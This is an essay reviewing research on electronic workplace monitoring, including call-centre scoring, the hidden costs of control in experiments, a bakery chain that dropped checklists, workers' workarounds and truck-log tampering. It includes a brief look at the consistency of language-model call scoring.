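Employers can count how many customers ring again within a set period, such as a week. This comes closer to measuring solved problems than handle time does, but the count includes people with a new problem and misses those who gave up. It can also be unfair to an agent who gave a correct answer that the customer didn't like.

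### What monitored staff come to regard as good work

Much of the early evidence for harm comes from office workers whose main job wasn't answering phones. In *Computerized performance monitoring systems*, Irving, Higgins and Safayeni (1986) compared 50 clerical workers at two organisations that used computerised monitoring with 94 in similar jobs at three that didn't. The workers reported that managers put too much weight on quantity and too little on quality, but they also associated monitoring with higher productivity and more accurate and complete assessments of people's work.

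Grant, Higgins and Irving studied claims processors at a Canadian insurance company in "Computerized Performance Monitors: Are They Costing You Customers?" (1988). Bhave reports that 80% of the monitored employees said the quantity they produced mattered most in performance evaluations, while 85% of the unmonitored employees said the quality of their work did.

The monitored employees may simply have been right in their beliefs about what their managers wanted, but there were signs that behaviour changed as well. A trade-journal summary from August 1988, *Thank You for Using AT&(click)*, describes how claims processors who had caught up on their work were supposed to take the most complex cases from colleagues who had fallen behind. The quotas made most of them reluctant, and cases that needed long enquiries with customers stayed under piles of easy ones. The monitored workers could meet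 their targets by choosing easy claims, without processing any single claim badly. A call-centre agent can't choose her calls in the same way, though she can transfer a difficult caller to someone else.

Grant and Higgins's larger survey, *The Impact of Computerized Performance Monitoring on Service Work* (1991), is more reassuring. They collected responses from 1,498 workers in 51 Canadian service organisations and tested how workers' priorities varied with which tasks the system measured, how often, whose work it covered and who saw the results. They concluded that monitoring may not increase production and that, even if it does, it "need not reduce the importance of service". In their earlier work, which Bhave cites, employees who thought managers cared more about the number of calls than about service paid more attention to service.

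The multitask model doesn't predict that last result unless attention to calls and attention to service are complements. Another possible explanation is that people who take their managers' wishes seriously rate every part of the job as important in a survey. The survey measured how important workers considered service, but a worker can value service and still hurry a customer off the phone. The 1991 study is therefore good evidence that monitoring doesn't necessarily change what workers care about, but weaker evidence about the service customers receive.

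### Monitoring and emotional labour

Call-centre agents also have to manage the feelings they show, for instance by sounding warm to a caller who is shouting. Psychologists call this emotional labour. It is part of the service, and a worn-out agent may find it harder to do well.

David Holman, Claire Chissick and Peter Totterdell surveyed 347 agents in two British call centres for "The Effects of Performance Monitoring on Emotional Labor and Well-Being in Call Centers" (2002). They examined three aspects of monitoring separately. Agents reported better well-being where monitoring came with clear criteria and prompt feedback, and where they thought it was meant to develop rather than punish them. They reported much worse well-being where monitoring felt intense. This link depended partly on how much control agents had over their work and how well their supervisors supported them, which fits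 Karasek's argument about demands and control.

The researchers expected emotional labour to explain the link between monitoring and well-being, on the theory that monitored agents fake more cheerfulness and exhaust themselves. Emotional labour was related to both, but it didn't explain the link in the way they predicted. Because the survey took place at one point in time, it also can't rule out that exhausted people experience the same monitoring as more intense. The survey supports claims about agents' health more than claims about customers.

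The finding about purpose has some support from the United States. *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021) combined data on 1,894 call-centre workers with interviews and focus groups, and found that unions could reduce emotional exhaustion by getting employers to monitor fairly and use the results for staff development.

### Does more frequent scoring improve calls?

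The best-known evidence for a benefit is *The Invisible Eye?*. In the first of its two studies, outside consultants listened to randomly selected calls at the financial firm and scored each from 0 to 100. Agents got the results soon afterwards. Bhave analysed 4,207 calls by 248 agents over three months to test whether agents did worse when more time had passed since their last assessment.

Agents scored slightly lower after longer gaps between assessments. Each extra day was associated with a score 0.04 points lower, after adjusting for the customer's attitude and the agent's previous score. Bhave points out that going from daily to monthly assessment would therefore lower scores by 1.2 points, or about a fifth of the standard deviation. But most of the gaps were shorter than ten days, and the difference between one day and ten is less than half a point. Without those adjustments, the correlation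 between gap length and score was close to zero. Since the consultants chose calls at random, chance should explain many of the differences in timing, which makes this evidence more convincing than an ordinary comparison between closely and loosely watched staff. Some long gaps may have another cause, such as a holiday, and an agent who has just come back may be out of practice.

The second study covered 204 agents and their 24 supervisors at two other organisations. Supervisors reported how much they used electronic monitoring for each agent and rated the agent's work. Separate quality departments scored the calls. The raw correlation between monitoring and supervisors' ratings was weak (0.18), and there was almost none between monitoring and the independent call scores (0.05).

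A raw correlation could hide a benefit if supervisors watch struggling agents more closely. Bhave therefore predicted each supervisor's use of monitoring from their time in the organisation, how trusting they were, and how useful and easy to use they found the system. He then tested whether agents did better where these characteristics predicted more monitoring. By this method, each additional point on a five-point monitoring scale raised call scores by about 3 points out of 100, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 5.4.

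The adjusted figure is less certain than its margin of error suggests. The method works only if the four characteristics affect agents solely through monitoring. This is doubtful for experience, because a long-serving supervisor probably gives better advice however many calls she listens to. With only 24 supervisors, a few good ones could also produce much of the result.

Monitored agents also got higher ratings for doing more than their job required, such as helping others. This is the kind of work that the multitask model predicts people will neglect. However, the same supervisors rated both this behaviour and the agents' ordinary performance, and the two ratings were strongly correlated (0.73). Bhave acknowledges that supervisors may have based both ratings on their overall impression of each agent.

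Neither study compared monitored agents with unmonitored ones. In the second study, the system already timed every agent, and extra attention from a supervisor seems to have helped a little. Bhave had no access to the agents' handle times, so he couldn't tell whether better scores came with longer calls. The Association for Psychological Science's *Can Electronic Monitoring Improve Employee Performance?* quotes his warning that excessive monitoring might harm performance by seeming unfair or taking away autonomy.

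### Who cheats when checks fall

Frequent checks might also deter dishonesty. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, tested this in the call centres of a telephone solicitation firm. Employees earned more when they reported more successful calls, so they had a reason to claim agreements that customers hadn't given. The firm audited some of the reported successes by ringing the customers back. The researchers varied the audit rate and tracked how false claims changed.

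A significant fraction of employees cheated more when audits became rarer, as economists would predict of people who weigh the gain against the risk of getting caught. But a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour, and employees' responses were related to how well they felt the employer treated them in general.

An average would hide this split. If a fifth of a centre's staff would cheat without audits, dropping the audits might do little visible harm at first, and the harm would grow if the other four-fifths left or lost patience with the firm. These audits also checked a plain fact, whether the customer had agreed, which leaves much less room for error than scoring a call for "ownership of the problem".

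How a centre uses its figures can give workers new reasons to cheat. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List analysed more than 6,500 calls to donors by more than 80 workers. Paying workers by their rank against each other raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. League tables could have a similar but milder effect. A Teleperformance worker in Greece told Dencik and colleagues that the tables made people competitive and that "everyone performs for themselves".

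### Good service or a good script?

All of this assumes that a call score measures quality. The financial firm Bhave studied used a checklist of 20 items in five groups, which covered both substance, such as obtaining the right information and giving thorough answers, and manner, such as opening the call properly and projecting an enthusiastic tone. The consultants combined the items into one score, so an agent might partly make up for a poor answer with a cheerful greeting.

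The consultants also rated each customer's attitude at the start and end of the call, from negative to delighted, which allows a rough check of whether the scores captured good service. If they did, one would expect an agent's higher-scoring calls to end with happier customers, but the correlation was −0.02, practically zero. Among calls where customers started with similar attitudes, those that ended one step higher on the attitude scale scored about 1 point more out of 100.

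This doesn't prove that the scores were worthless. Customers can be pleased with a wrong answer or annoyed by a correct one, and a call to check an account balance seldom delights anyone. In the second study, the quality departments' scores correlated with supervisors' ratings at 0.42, which suggests that they partly reflected what supervisors valued, although supervisors also used the scores to give feedback, which may have influenced their ratings. But nobody checked whether the customers' problems stayed solved, so better scores could mean better help or better compliance with the checklist.

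Luca, who worked for Teleperformance in Greece, told Dencik and colleagues that "you are meant to please the system" instead of helping the caller. A BT worker said that advisers started with 10 or 11 targets and that the number could rise to 16. More targets can cover more of the job, but each one also gives the agent another demand to meet besides the customer's.

### Software that scores every call

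Language models can now read the transcript of every call and fill in the checklist, which largely solves the problem of small samples. At the financial firm, with four scored calls per agent, about 43% of the variation in scores within a team reflected real differences between agents. Scoring 100 calls per agent would raise that share to about 95%, if the software scored as consistently as the consultants did.

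Errors in the same direction don't average out, however. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 language models for such errors in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. They did the work at Observe.AI, which sells call-centre software, though their results were unfavourable to such software. In 3,000 real transcripts, they changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the agent's name, or replaced "I understand" with "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that", and then compared the models' evaluations of the two versions.

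Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no verdicts flipped, which would change about one to three answers per call on a 20-question checklist. Information about the agent's history had the largest effect, flipping up to 16.4% of verdicts. Instructing the models to be fair helped only modestly, and more accurate models weren't necessarily fairer.

A flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it measures inconsistency, not necessarily bias. Random errors in an agent's scores will mostly cancel out over a month. The effect of past scores is more worrying, because if a model marks agents down for having scored badly before, those who have improved will find it hard to show it, however many calls the software reads.

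Researchers usually judge scoring software by whether it agrees with people. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), three trained annotators and two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored the same retail and telecom calls using the same definitions. The models' scores were close to the annotators' on some measures and notably different on others. The agents on these calls were AI systems, so agreement might be higher or lower on calls handled by human staff. Newer models may also do better.

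But even if the software agreed perfectly with human scorers, it would only reproduce their scores, which at the financial firm were almost unrelated to how customers felt at the end of the call. A centre that wants to know whether its software recognises good service would do better to compare the software's scores with records of which customers rang back, and to phone a sample of those who didn't.

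## Discretionary effort and the cost of distrust

Discretionary effort is effort a worker gives beyond what the employer can require or check. A call-centre agent might ring a customer the next day to check that a repair worked, or spend part of her break showing a new colleague how refunds work. No rule requires this, and neither her call times nor her call scores reflect it. Most workplaces rely on such effort, which is why unions can put pressure on an employer by telling members to do only what their contracts require.

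In the multitask model, monitoring harms unmeasured work because tasks compete for a worker's time and energy. A packer with plenty of both could speed up and still check every label. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some unmeasured work willingly, and their model holds that willingness constant. But if monitoring offends the packer, she may become less willing to check labels, and her discretionary effort can fall even when she has the time and energy for it. Hiring more packers would help if she lacked time, but it wouldn't restore her willingness.

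### The argument from distrust

Frey (1993), in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort*, made an early version of this argument in economics. Employers and workers often have what he called a psychological contract, unwritten expectations about how each will treat the other. Where one exists, workers take closer monitoring as a sign of distrust and put in less effort. Frey called this the crowding-out effect and contrasted it with the disciplining effect, in which people work harder because someone might catch them slacking.

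To conclude that monitoring backfires, one needs four premises:

1. Some workers give more than the employer could force them to give.
2. They regard the monitoring as a sign of distrust.
3. They respond by giving less.
4. What they withhold is worth more than what the monitoring gets out of everyone else.

An employer could accept the first three points and still be right to monitor. Suppose 40% of workers give no effort unless someone makes them, while the other 60% freely give 30 units. Requiring everyone to give at least 5 units raises average effort by 2 units per worker, all of it from the 40%. But if the willing workers each cut back by more than about 3.3 units in response, the employer loses overall.

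With a minimum of 20 units, the rule gains 8 units per worker, and the willing workers would have to cut back by more than 13.3 units each to cancel that. They can cut only 10, from 30 to 20, because the rule doesn't let them go below 20. Weak control is therefore the most likely to backfire, since it gains little from the shirkers and leaves everyone else plenty of room to retaliate.

The third premise relies on reciprocity, the tendency to treat others as they treat us. IZA World of Labor's *Fairness and motivation* describes a gift-exchange game that economists often use to study it. An employer sets a wage, and a worker who accepts it then decides how hard to work. In experiments, many people respond to a generous wage with extra effort, although a purely selfish worker would do as little as possible. By the same reasoning, workers could plausibly put in less effort when their employer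 treats them with suspicion.

Workers might also reduce their effort even if they don't resent being monitored. Gaechter, Kessler and Koenigstein (2008) point out that explicit incentives may turn a relationship based on goodwill into a commercial one, in which the worker weighs up what her effort will earn her. The economist Dirk Sliwka suggested that workers learn from checks how other people behave. If the boss checks, a worker may infer that many of her colleagues are slacking and see no reason to work harder than they do.

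### A game with 120 points

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this argument in "The Hidden Costs of Control" (2006). The title refers to the voluntary effort lost when a principal imposes control. Falk and Kosfeld paired students anonymously as principals and agents. The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent could give up any number of points, and the principal received double, so an agent who gave 20 points kept 100 and the principal got 40. Giving points stood in for work, which benefits the employer more than it burdens the worker.

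Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. A selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose the minimum.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when free | Average given when controlled | Principal's average income when agent was free | Principal's average income when agent was controlled |
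|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 | 53.4 | 50.8 |

The lowest minimum cost principals half their income, while the highest made almost no difference. This is what we would expect from the arithmetic above. The game had no second task, so agents can't have moved their effort elsewhere.

In another version, the experimenters set the minimum of 10 themselves, and agents gave much more than when a principal had chosen the same minimum. Agents seem to have objected much more to the principal's decision to control them than to the limit itself. This is good evidence for the second premise. One weakness is that each agent had to state in advance what she would give in both cases, and considering them together may have exaggerated the difference.

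In "Hidden costs of control" (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the 5-point and 10-point versions four times, with 476 people. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but the costs were usually too small to seriously reduce the gains from control. The repetitions therefore support the first three premises much better than the fourth.

The researchers also gave people Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire about how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces. These answers did resemble the original ones. To find out why the game and the questionnaire disagreed, the researchers ran the game with another 228 people and paid everyone a flat fee whatever they chose. Hidden costs now clearly outweighed the benefits of control. One likely reason is that people lose nothing by being generous when the points are worthless. They may then promise a trusting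 principal more than they would really give, which makes the drop under control larger. Surveys that ask workers how they would react to monitoring may therefore overstate the damage.

The size of the effect may also depend on where it is studied. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) note that laboratories in different countries have found different shares of control-averse people, and that the evidence is mixed on whether crowding out is substantial.

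### Identifying euro coins

In a real job, a resentful worker can choose how to retaliate. Belot and Schröder (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, hired 91 students in Germany to identify the value and country of origin of euro coins. Each student took home four boxes containing 780 coins worth €114.70 and agreed to return them at an exact time the next day. The pay was €20. Students could do the work carelessly, come back late or steal coins, and the researchers recorded all three.

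About a third of the students faced no checks. Another third knew that the researchers would check one box and deduct €1 if it contained more than ten mistakes. For the rest, the deduction was €15 and the limit was two mistakes.

| | No checks | €1 penalty | €15 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Students with at most two mistakes | 37% | 40% | 35% |
| Average delay in returning the coins | 0.8 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
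| Average working time, as students reported it | 112 minutes | 113 minutes | 124 minutes |
| Students who stole | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 31 |

The small penalty made no difference to accuracy. With the large one, students made a third fewer mistakes on average. Belot and Schröder put the reduction at 40%, but they seem to have read a regression coefficient as a percentage. Even the smaller figure is uncertain, because the number of mistakes varied enormously between students. The averages differ by 3.3 mistakes, with a standard error of about 3.6. The regression makes the result look much more certain because it assumes far less variation between students than there was. The large penalty also did not increase the share of students who made at most two mistakes.

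Students who faced either penalty were about 35 percentage points more likely to return the coins late, although the average delay was short. Theft didn't change. The thieves mostly wanted rare coins, such as a 50-cent piece from the Vatican, and the coins they took had a total face value of €1.53.

Belot and Schröder used the pattern of lateness to test the competing explanations. If students had sacrificed punctuality for accuracy, lateness should have risen mainly under the €15 penalty, where they made fewer mistakes. But it rose just as much under the €1 penalty, where they worked no longer and no better than students who faced no checks. If the checks had taught students that most people behave badly, as in Sliwka's theory, there might have been more mistakes and theft too. The researchers conclude that students retaliated for being distrusted, in the way that harmed them least. The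 journal version of *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* keeps this interpretation.

But the checks also required students to make a second trip to collect their full pay, which could explain the lateness too. Students who faced no checks got their €20 when they returned the coins, while the others got part of it then and the rest later, usually the next day. Someone annoyed about the trip might make less effort to be on time for the appointment, even without feeling distrusted. Both penalties involved the trip, so this would also explain why lateness rose equally under each.

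### Hard pictures and easy ones

For "Adverse Effects of Control?" (2024), Holger Herz and Christian Zihlmann designed a job to make control as likely as possible to do harm. They hired 693 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. They earned $1 for extracting five pieces of information from each of 20 pictures of a lacrosse match, and could skip a picture by marking it as unreadable. Everyone did one set on these terms. Before the second set, half of them learned that they would get nothing if they marked more than eight pictures as unreadable.

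Anyone who wanted to shirk could easily evade the rule by marking a picture as readable and typing nonsense. Herz and Zihlmann deliberately chose a weak control so that its disciplining effect would not hide any resentment.

Workers under the rule skipped fewer readable pictures, so a manager who counted only skipped pictures would have thought the rule was working. But they also got 16.8% more pictures wrong than they would have without it, and 5.5% fewer right. Shirking workers who typed nonsense can't explain most of the fall in correct answers, because typing nonsense for a readable picture they would otherwise have skipped doesn't change the number they get right. Workers must also have made mistakes on pictures that they would otherwise have got right.

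The loss came from the more diligent workers. The number of correct pictures fell by 8.7% among those who had spent longer than average on the first set and didn't detectably change among the others.

The effect also depended on difficulty. The rule reduced correct answers by 20.5% on the hardest third of the pictures and by 8.3% on the middle third, with no significant change on the easiest. These percentages exaggerate the contrast between hard and medium pictures, because people got few of the hard ones right even without the rule. Each worker got about 0.26 fewer hard pictures right and 0.3 fewer medium ones. The results do support the conclusion that control did harm where the work took some effort. A worker who wants to give less has little to gain from botching an easy picture. If an employer cares most about difficult work, the average fall of 5.5% will understate the harm.

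Herz and Zihlmann expect that a moderately effective version of their rule would have improved performance overall, and they don't conclude that employers should avoid control. They also caution that they introduced the rule into an existing working relationship, and that people who join a firm knowing about its controls may not take offence.

### Removing checklists from bakeries

These jobs lasted only minutes or hours. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Really Kneaded*, ran a ten-month experiment at a German bakery chain with 145 shops, where staff had to deal with 22 checklists. Workers estimated the lists took more than five hours a week. The researchers asked staff how useful each list was and how long it took. The company then removed two of the least popular lists from a random half of its shops.

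Staff had to sign the operational checklist every day to confirm that they had done things like make eye contact and smile at customers. The daily protocol recorded the cash in the tills, products that had sold out, computer problems and messages for the next shift. Head office seldom looked at either, but staff could lose their jobs for falsifying one.

Friebel and colleagues express the gain from removing a checklist as

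c + θ − m × p × k

Here c is the cost of the time the list takes, and θ is the indirect cost, such as the damage from staff feeling distrusted. The last term is the value of the list, which is the chance that a problem arises (p) times the cost of the problem (k) times the chance that the list catches it (m). A surgical checklist can be worth keeping even if surgeons find it insulting, because k is huge. It is hard to imagine a similar case for signing a form about smiling, where k is much smaller.

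Sales were 2.7% higher in the shops without the two lists, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Neither losses from waste and theft nor undercover shoppers' scores got detectably worse. In a survey that 35% of workers answered, staff at these shops reported more trust between themselves and head office (by 0.28 standard deviations) and more commitment to their shop (by 0.21 standard deviations).

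The extra sales might have come from saved time instead of goodwill, since the two lists had taken each worker about 70 minutes a week. If so, most of the gain should have come at busy times, when customers were waiting. Sales rose about as much in quiet hours as in busy ones, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

The company also sent the shops a message from its chief operating officer saying that it trusted them to manage without the lists. The experiment therefore tested a gesture of trust along with the removal of the lists, and a company that dropped paperwork without such a message might gain less. Sales were still 3% higher in the second five months, so the effect wasn't just brief gratitude.

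Before the company chose the shops, its regional managers had predicted which ones would benefit. Sales rose by 5.2% in the shops where they expected an improvement, and there was no effect in the others. The managers often gave a shop's lack of problems as their reason, which corresponds to a low p in the formula. In about a third of cases, they mentioned that staff would enjoy being rid of the lists.

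In the shops that dropped the lists, workers who had completed an apprenticeship became less likely to quit, while untrained workers became more likely to. Friebel and colleagues suggest that untrained workers had benefited from the structure the lists gave them. Ten managers quit in the shops that kept the lists and four in the shops that dropped them, though fourteen departures are too few for a precise estimate.

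After the experiment, the company abolished the operational checklist everywhere but brought back the daily protocol, which some workers had found useful. So staff were more willing to record things when the record helped the next shift.

### When discipline outweighs resentment

Landry, Lange and colleagues, in *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets*, looked for hidden costs in an ordinary labour market and found little sign of them. Their experiment involved workers raising money for an organisation and used data from nearly 3,000 households. The workers reciprocated, but they worked hardest when a reward depended on what they did rather than being unconditional.

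This is evidence against the view that explicit incentives generally destroy goodwill, but it is weaker evidence against Frey, because a conditional reward is not much like an inspection. A worker promised a bonus for good results has less reason to feel accused than one told that someone will check her for mistakes. The sample is also effectively smaller than it sounds if each worker visited many households, because the question was how the workers would react.

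Frey's theory allows for such cases. He expected crowding out to outweigh discipline where principal and agent have a personal relationship, and the reverse where the relationship is abstract, as in a competitive market. Some early survey evidence fits this prediction. Managers worked fewer hours when their chief executive monitored them closely, but more when a parent company did. However, hours are a crude measure of effort, and the two groups of managers may have differed in other ways.

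In *Does monitoring decrease work effort*, Dickinson and Villeval (2008) tested the theory in the laboratory. The agent did a real task on a computer for a wage of 100 points. If an audit found that output was somewhat below a target, the wage fell to 60, and if output was far below, it fell to 20. The principal chose the probability of an audit, from zero to certainty, and had to pay for anything above 20%. Some people faced a stranger each time. Others kept the same partner, introduced themselves at the start and knew they could comment on each other's decisions at the end.

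The agent gave up about 20 points on average to reach the target. An agent who fell somewhat short lost 40 points, but only if there was an audit. A selfish agent should therefore meet the target once the chance of an audit reaches 50%, because the expected loss from falling short is then also 20 points.

Many principals paid to monitor, and most agents worked harder when they did, even in pairs who had met. According to the working paper, Dickinson and Villeval (2004), crowding out appeared only when the principal audited more often than was needed to make a selfish agent work, the two people knew each other, and the principal profited from the agent's output. When the principal earned a fixed fee, agents may have seen the audits as enforcing a fair rule.

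The threshold makes sense because a selfish agent already has enough reason to comply at 50%, so raising the chance to 80% adds little discipline but may still insult the agent. Falk and Kosfeld's 5-point minimum was far weaker, but it also insulted agents without securing much from them. The bakery's operational checklist is a third example, since head office seldom read it. In all three cases, control did the most harm where it offended people and had little power to change what the unwilling ones did.

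### Which jobs and workers

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence that distrust reduces effort comes from online workers who had been diligent before the control was introduced, and from a bakery chain where trained staff in well-run shops had to sign forms that few people read. The coin experiment provides further evidence from students on a one-day job, subject to the doubt about the second trip. In Nagin and colleagues' study, some call-centre employees didn't cheat more when audits became rarer. This supports the first premise, that some people behave well without supervision, but those employees might not have minded the audits.

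Some truck drivers seem to react this way too. Friebel and colleagues cite an experiment in Liberia (de Rochambeau 2022) in which truckers randomly chosen for monitoring worked harder overall, but some cut their output. None of these studies covers warehouse pickers, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect among them. Software chooses a picker's next item and times her handling of it, so she has fewer ways to give or withhold extra effort. Her relationship with a company as large as Amazon is also closer to what Frey called abstract. But the manager who asks her to account for 34 minutes of idle time is someone she sees every day, and she can still decide how carefully to place an item on the shelf.

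It is also unclear how long resentment lasts. Herz and Zihlmann's caution suggests that people who have always worked under a control may barely notice it. But the bakery's trained staff, who had typically been there for more than ten years, still responded when the lists disappeared, so familiarity evidently hadn't reconciled all of them to the control. The people who mind most may also leave or never apply. A company that has monitored its staff closely for years could then find little resentment among the remaining workers, while still paying to recruit and train replacements for those who resented the monitoring and left.

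## Workarounds and false records

Workers under pressure from a metric can resort to workarounds, which are departures from the prescribed method that satisfy the metric or get the work done despite it. People use the word for three different things: changing the record without changing the work, breaking a rule to meet the target, and using a better method that the rules forbid.

For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein placed three students as ordinary workers on the assembly lines of a Chinese mobile phone factory. Only three managers in the plant of 14,000 people knew who they were. Each line had an hourly production target, and a whiteboard at the front showed the results for each hour. The students' colleagues soon taught them quicker ways to do their tasks, and how to appear to follow the official method when a manager came by.

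| What workers did | Kind of workaround | Effect on the work | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote 240 units on the whiteboard every hour without checking the count | False record | None | Use the computer's count, and ask why an honest bad hour causes trouble |
| Inspected two circuit boards at once | Rule broken to keep up | Faster, but may miss faults | Allow enough time for inspection, then enforce the rule |
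| Scanned bar-code labels while they were still on the roll, then stuck them on | Better method the rules forbid | Much faster | Test the method and change the rule |

If a manager punished every departure from the rules, the whiteboards would be accurate but labelling would be slower. Tolerating every departure would keep labelling quick but also allow careless inspections to continue.

It can be hard to tell whether a workaround is harmful. Some operators cut the fingertips off their protective gloves to handle small parts faster, and one said that managers required gloves on some tasks just for show. He may have been right, but if the gloves protected circuit boards from static, the damage might not appear until a customer had used the phone for months. Although workers often know more than managers about how a job is done, they often know less about what happens to the product afterwards.

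### Simulated activity in offices

Some office monitoring software treats typing and mouse movements as signs of work, so staff can look busy by simulating them. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees in its wealth-management business after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity. Bloomberg reported the dismissals, citing the bank's filings with the brokerage industry's regulator.

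Dismissals for simulating activity don't show how common the practice is, because they leave out anyone who wasn't caught or who kept their job. They also don't show how much work went undone, because someone who simulates activity may be asleep or may be reading a long contract on paper and want that time to count as work.

When some employees fake activity, the activity figures become a poor guide to who is working. Honest colleagues also look worse, because their ordinary pauses stand out against the faked, unbroken activity.

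### Tampering with truck logs

A false driving log can put a tired driver on the road. Electronic logging devices were meant to end the falsification that was easy with paper logs. But Commercial Carrier Journal's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze* (2025) says reports emerged in 2025 that some vendors were phoning carriers to offer help with cheating. Dills (2026), in *How troopers tackle remote ELD manipulation, 'chameleon' operations*, reports that Tennessee inspectors have seen someone alter a driver's log remotely while the truck was stopped at the roadside.

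Inspectors have had a specific violation code for tampering since 1 April 2026, and they can order offenders off the road. In the first two months, about half the states recorded fewer than ten such violations. Tennessee was one of them, even though its inspectors had watched tampering happen. A low count may therefore only mean that tampering is hard to detect. Arizona recorded far more, but one inspection can produce several violations. An Overdrive headline reports 281 violations from 115 inspections there.

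The cheating also harms honest carriers. A competitor that ignores the hours limits can promise deliveries that an honest carrier can't. According to Dills, some fraudulent fleets invent lease agreements to operate under another carrier's registration number. That carrier may then get the fleet's violations on its own record and have to challenge them through a slow appeals system.

Tampering also makes official compliance figures less reliable. The reports date from 2025, so they give little reason to doubt the fall in hours violations just after the 2017 mandate. But a low violation rate in recent years could partly reflect better cheating.

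The trucking regulator, FMCSA, had made this easier by letting vendors certify their own products. It listed devices without testing them or verifying vendors' claims, according to a blog post by the consultant Brandon Wiseman quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had warned the agency to tighten its requirements to prevent fake logs, FreightWaves reported.

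In December 2025 FMCSA announced a new vetting process. Staff now check a vendor's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with earlier ones, including those for devices the agency has banned. This should make it harder for a banned vendor to return under a new name, but it can't show what an approved vendor will later do to a customer's records.

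FMCSA also removed 38 devices from its approved list in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). Commercial Carrier Journal later put the total since January 2025 at 90. The agency generally doesn't say what was wrong with a device, so these figures can't show how many vendors helped drivers cheat.

### Do monitored people feel less responsible?

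Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stripped of agency* that monitoring might increase rule-breaking even where it creates no new motive, because people under surveillance feel less in control of their conduct and therefore less responsible for it. Psychologists use the term moral disengagement for the ways people stop applying their own standards to what they do. A monitored worker, for example, might feel that her employer has taken charge of her behaviour, so catching her misconduct is the employer's job.

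*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, a 2022 Harvard Business Review article, describes two studies. In the first, researchers surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored employees were substantially more likely to break rules, for instance by stealing equipment or deliberately working slowly. But employers may monitor more closely where staff already steal, so the survey can't show which came first.

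The second study was an experiment with another 200 employees. The researchers gave everyone a series of tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half that they were under electronic surveillance. The people who believed they were watched cheated more. The experiment avoids the main problem with the survey because the researchers decided who was monitored.

However, the experiment is a poor guide to how much monitoring increases misconduct at work. People in a short study have no job to lose, so surveillance deters them less than it would employees. The survey also covers a wide range of behaviour. Thiel told Brink News that "deviance" in his research runs from sabotage and theft to being late or not working as hard. An increase in lateness would matter much less than an increase in theft.

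Other studies found different results. In Nagin and colleagues' call centres, some employees cheated more when audits became rarer. Those audits checked exactly what employees were tempted to lie about, whereas Thiel's participants were told only that they were under surveillance. A specific check could deter the misconduct it covers, while general surveillance weakens people's restraint in other areas. But Belot and Schröder's coin experiment does not support the second part of this explanation. If checks on accuracy had made students feel less responsible, theft should have increased, and it did not. However, with only three thieves in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect.

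Loss of responsibility also differs from the resentment that Frey and others describe. A resentful worker wants to give her employer less, while one who feels less responsible may break rules without wanting to retaliate, and may cheat customers or colleagues as readily as the firm. Fair treatment should help in both cases, and Thiel and colleagues found that monitored people who felt fairly treated were less likely to lose their sense of agency. Johnathan Williams, who manages a Love's store in Wyoming and is monitored himself, said in Cowboy State Daily's *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022) that heavy-handed monitoring provokes passive-aggressive behaviour that can be hard to catch.

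### Assembly lines behind a curtain

Many of the tricks that operators at the phone factory hid made production faster. When a manager approached, they switched to the official method and output fell. The operators had little to gain from breaking the rules, because they earned a flat rate per shift and a line that finished early had to wait.

Operators left the suggestion boxes empty, and they gave Bernstein's students two main reasons for hiding these improvements. First, managers wanted data showing that a new method was worth adopting, and operators who repeated a task 2,400 times a shift had no time to collect any. Second, if something then went wrong on the line, managers would blame whoever had departed from the official chart, even if that person had been trying to fix the problem.

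Bernstein returned about ten months later to run an experiment. He had planned to make the work more visible, but when engineers hung a curtain between two lines, an operator remarked that people would be much more productive if curtains went all the way round. To test her idea, he randomly chose two of the factory's 16 comparable lines, each with a day and a night shift, and enclosed them in curtains for five months. Managers could still walk in, and the computer system still counted every finished unit and defect.

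| | Defect-free units per hour before | Defect-free units per hour after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines behind curtains | 216 | 240 | up 11% |
| Other lines | 219 | 218 | practically none |

Bernstein describes the gain from the curtains as 10–15% at its highest. He estimates the average gain at 14.5 to 24.9 units an hour, or about 7% to 12%, depending on how he adjusts for differences between lines and days.

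People sometimes work harder merely because they know someone is studying them. That is unlikely to explain the gains on the curtained lines, because night-shift workers believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, and their output still rose. It rose by 35 units an hour, compared with 13 during the day. The larger gain at night is a little odd if the curtains worked by hiding the line from managers, since factories usually have fewer managers around at night.

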